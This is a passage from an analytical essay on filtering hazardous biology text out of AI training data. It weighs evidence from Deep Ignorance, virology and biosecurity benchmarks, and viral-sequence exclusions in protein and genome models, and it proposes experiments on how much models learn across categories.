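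For most of its two-pass filtering, the team used a much lower threshold, which removes more. Even so, the classifier cut removals from 9.4% to 5.0% of documents in the last stage of training, where the team had added more specialised text. Models trained with both passes throughout scored 35.3% on the biothreat questions, compared with 35.4% for models trained with the keyword filter alone. The two-pass models apparently learned little of what the benchmark measures from the extra documents that the second pass let through. A developer who widens a filter's scope should therefore plan for a second pass from the start.

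### What disappears with the hazardous text

The filter in the *Deep Ignorance* study wrongly removed some documents that are not about biology. A random sample of removed documents includes a news report on oil prices and an encyclopedia article on a college basketball tournament, both of which mention COVID-19, as well as a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. Each contained at least two terms on the keyword list, and the classifier then confirmed it for removal.

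Filters for other categories would probably also remove some unexpected text. A toxin filter might remove reports of murder trials, detective stories and cosmetic clinics' pages on wrinkle treatments, as well as medical and food-safety text. A filter for crop and livestock diseases might remove commodity price reports, gardening forums and news of export bans, as well as advice to farmers. A filter for animal viruses that could infect people might remove birdwatchers' records, bat conservation leaflets and travel health pages.

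Losing general biology text does more harm than losing a few basketball articles, which matters little. Textbooks often use a dangerous example to explain an ordinary process. A chapter on how nerves control muscles, for instance, may describe a toxin that blocks the signal. If a filter removes many such chapters, the model may give worse answers about anaesthesia and muscle disease, which its developer never meant to filter. A wider filter could also remove text on how fungi overcome resistant crops, which plant breeders use to develop better ones, and on influenza's movement between birds and people, a common classroom example of how viruses evolve.

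A model with a gap in its training data may produce a fluent but wrong answer instead of declining to answer. A farmer asking about a sick goat would have no way of telling that the model was trained on very little veterinary science. Giving the model a manual would help, but the farmer would first have to suspect a problem.

Standard tests could easily miss such a gap. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college questions to check that filtering had spared harmless biology. They left out questions on virology and medical genomics because these overlapped heavily with the biothreat questions. That makes sense for showing that a filter is well aimed, but it leaves the harmless biology most likely to suffer untested. A model could also lose most of its knowledge of cattle disease and still answer every high-school question correctly.

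Excluding data from models trained on sequences may already have hindered some useful work. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, a paper on a model built for virology, says that "technical and biosafety challenges" have limited the use of the ESM and Evo models in that field. It doesn't separate the two causes, so it can't show how much safeguards contributed.

### Good tests for viruses, few for anything else

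The Virology Capabilities Test is one of the most prominent tests of hazardous biological knowledge. Its questions cover practical laboratory work with viruses, including why an experiment has gone wrong, but leave out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%.

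The version released in July 2026 has 279 questions, of which 172 require images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results on the other 107 for Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, and 12 other open models. Experts scored 21.1% on these questions, Beam scored 52%, and the best model scored 56.4%.

This kind of test is useful for judging a filter because its scoring rule means guessing rarely works. A question with four statements has 15 possible selections, and one with ten has 1,023. On the four-choice questions by Li and colleagues, blind guessing scores 25%, and O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer scores 46%. A filtered model could therefore do fairly well on those questions while knowing almost nothing about the subject.

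The question format can even change how effective a filter appears. O'Brien and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which the model rated each possible answer separately, without being shown the alternatives. The unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered ones between 24% and 27%, about what chance would give. By that measure, filtering removed essentially all the knowledge the test could detect. But the same filtered models stayed well above chance on the ordinary multiple-choice version, so by that measure filtering removed only part of the knowledge.

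Small tests are also imprecise. With 107 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a drop of a few points after filtering could easily be due to which questions happened to be on the test.

The larger problem is that none of the tests of biological knowledge in the *Beam Model Technical Report* is devoted to toxins, plant diseases or animal diseases. Besides the virology test, the report uses one with 100 questions on laboratory work with human pathogens, such as influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses, one with 200 on routine molecular biology, and one with 96 on advanced research problems. A developer who used these tests to check a wider filter would learn a good deal about its effect on virology but almost nothing about its effect on the new categories.

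Toxins have been tested to some extent. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes the biology and chemistry questions by Li and colleagues as covering the synthesis of toxins, among other subjects, but it too gives toxins no separate score. Sorting the existing questions by subject and scoring the toxin questions separately would take very little work. If there were about 60 of them, the standard error would be more than six points, which is small enough to detect a large effect but not a small one.

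Toxins and farm diseases get more attention in *BioTIER*, by Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its 542 prompts test whether a model refuses dangerous biological requests and answers harmless ones. Of the 398 prompts that a model should refuse for general users, 26 concern designing or engineering toxins and 20 concern crop and livestock pathogens. The paper also reviews the field's main knowledge benchmarks, and none of those it describes is devoted to any of these subjects.

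They also put methodological details about high-impact agricultural pathogens in their top tier, which they would remove from training data and have models refuse to discuss with almost everyone. Toxin engineering is in the second tier, which they would open to verified scientists, although some top-tier subjects, such as large-scale production, include toxins too. Pannu and colleagues also gave toxins a lower priority than diseases that could cause a pandemic among animals or plants. But the Biosecurity Data Levels put no restrictions on data about crop fungi, so biosecurity specialists disagree about agricultural diseases.

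Refusal scores can't show whether a training-data filter worked. Marshall and colleagues count any substantive answer to a dangerous request as a failure, even if the answer is wrong, so a model that had lost all its knowledge of toxins but still tried to answer would score very badly. Refusal rates can also change without any change in the model's knowledge. When the team retested four leading models some weeks later, the share of dangerous prompts refused had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points in three of them. For one of these models, the provider's outer safety system had started blocking requests, which has no effect on the model's training.

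Beam had the highest score of the 13 models on the human pathogen test and the second-highest rate of refusing dangerous prompts, so a model that often refuses such prompts can still know a lot about pathogens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists data filtering among Reflection's safety measures, but the filtering it describes dealt with duplicates, personal data and material unsuitable for a workplace. A company can therefore truthfully say that it filters harmful content without having removed any biology content. Reflection plans to use filters aimed at particular harms for future models.

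The harmless half of BioTIER has a similar gap. Its 144 prompts cover 24 themes, including immunology, parasitology and protein engineering, but none is devoted to toxicology, food safety, plant disease or veterinary medicine. A model could refuse most questions from farmers and still score well on these prompts. To judge a wider filter, developers need tests of practical knowledge written by vets, plant pathologists and poison specialists, as well as tests of the expert knowledge they want to remove.

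### What excluding viruses did to ESM3 and Evo 2

The clearest measurements of how excluding data affects a model come from models of DNA and protein sequences. The open version of ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins, and Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Both exclusions removed some data on animal and plant viruses, but neither was designed to test filters for farm diseases or toxins.

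Researchers often test such models by having them rank mutations by their predicted effect on a protein, then comparing the ranking with laboratory measurements. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the exclusion made the open version of ESM3 substantially worse at this for viral proteins but hardly worse for others. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise blame the exclusion for Evo 2's poor predictions about human viruses.

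Missing data may not explain all of that weakness. *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* compares results on 41 sets of measurements from viral proteins with 33 from cellular ones, and finds that protein models generally do worse on the viral ones. This was true even of ESM-2, an older model whose training data included viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the exclusion. A low score on viruses is therefore not enough to show that an exclusion worked.

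Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training matching ESM-2-type models with and without viral proteins. They scored each model's agreement with the laboratory rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. In the largest models, leaving out viral proteins lowered the average score on viral proteins by 0.124. Results on 186 sets of measurements from other proteins were essentially unchanged.

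The effect grew with model size. Between the smallest and largest models, filtered models improved about a third as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. If language models behave the same way, experiments on small models will understate a filter's effect on large ones.

The drop varied widely between virus families. Most of it came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions hardly changed for two other families that the filter had excluded. A developer who saw only the average might think the exclusion had weakened the model on every virus. Text filters could be misjudged in the same way, because the average result on a biothreat test could look good even if filtering had achieved nothing on one subject.

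Widening the exclusion brought diminishing returns. At the second-largest model size, the widest version removed 42 times as many entries as the one limited to human-infecting viruses, but the resulting increase in the model's error on viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large. A developer might still think the wider exclusion worthwhile, because it barely worsened the model's predictions for other proteins. Later training can restore some of the ability that an exclusion removes, however wide the exclusion is.

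### Does removing one category weaken another?

The biosecurity effect of adding a category to a filter depends partly on how much a model can learn about one category from material on another. If papers on livestock viruses teach a model a good deal about human viruses, leaving them in the training data undermines a pandemic filter. A filter aimed only at human pandemics might also be unintentionally making models worse at veterinary questions, in which case farmers already face some of the drawbacks of a wider filter, even though nobody chose to widen it.

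Bloomfield and colleagues assume that training on a dataset mainly improves a model's closely related abilities, and they call for experiments that test this by including or excluding particular datasets. The protein results mostly support this assumption. When Maiwald and colleagues excluded only some virus families, performance fell mostly on those families. The exclusion also seemed to affect some other families, but those estimates are unreliable because they rest on few test sequences.

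Transfer between categories may well be stronger in language models than in protein models. A protein model learns patterns in sequences, and the patterns of one virus family may reveal little about another. A language model learns from explanations, and a paper on growing a plant virus in the laboratory may describe equipment, calculations and common mistakes that also apply to work on animal viruses. The model can connect the two through the words they share.

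In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biothreat papers that a language model had rewritten with false information, hoping to make dangerous knowledge harder to recover. Instead, the models' scores on biothreat questions often went up. The false papers can't have taught them the right answers, so the team suspects that the biological vocabulary made the models better at guessing. Veterinary papers could raise a score on pandemic questions in the same way, without passing on any dangerous knowledge. A study of transfer would need questions whose answers are hard to guess, such as those scored by exact match.

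The study would be simple to design but expensive to run. Researchers would sort a training collection into human pandemic pathogens, toxins, crop and livestock diseases, animal viruses that might infect people, and everything else. They would then train at least five models from scratch, one on the whole collection and four with one category missing. Every model would take the same tests of expert and practical knowledge in each category. The change in toxin scores after removing toxin papers would measure the filter's direct effect, and the change after removing livestock papers would measure transfer between the categories.

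Documents that belong to two categories need special treatment. If the researchers counted every anthrax paper as both a toxin and a livestock paper, removing one category would also remove part of the other, and the result would look like transfer. They could keep such papers in a separate group and train further models with and without it.

The experiment also needs a comparison model, trained after removing the same number of randomly chosen scientific papers. Suppose, hypothetically, that the unfiltered model scores 60% on veterinary questions, a model trained without pandemic papers scores 55%, and the comparison model scores 59%. Only four of the five lost points would come from the subject of the missing papers. With 100 questions, the standard error of each score would be about five points, which is larger than the effect. With 1,000 questions it would be about a point and a half,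 and comparing the models question by question would reduce the uncertainty further. The researchers should also repeat some training runs, because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance. Maiwald and colleagues were able to train each of their models only once.

A smaller version of this study would need no new training. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so anyone with a good set of questions on toxins, crop diseases or veterinary medicine could test whether a filter based on pandemic papers has already affected the models' performance on those subjects. The questions would have to be easier than those on the Virology Capabilities Test, which even experts mostly fail. The models are mid-sized and their developers never meant them to compete with the best, so both versions might score close to zero on that test.
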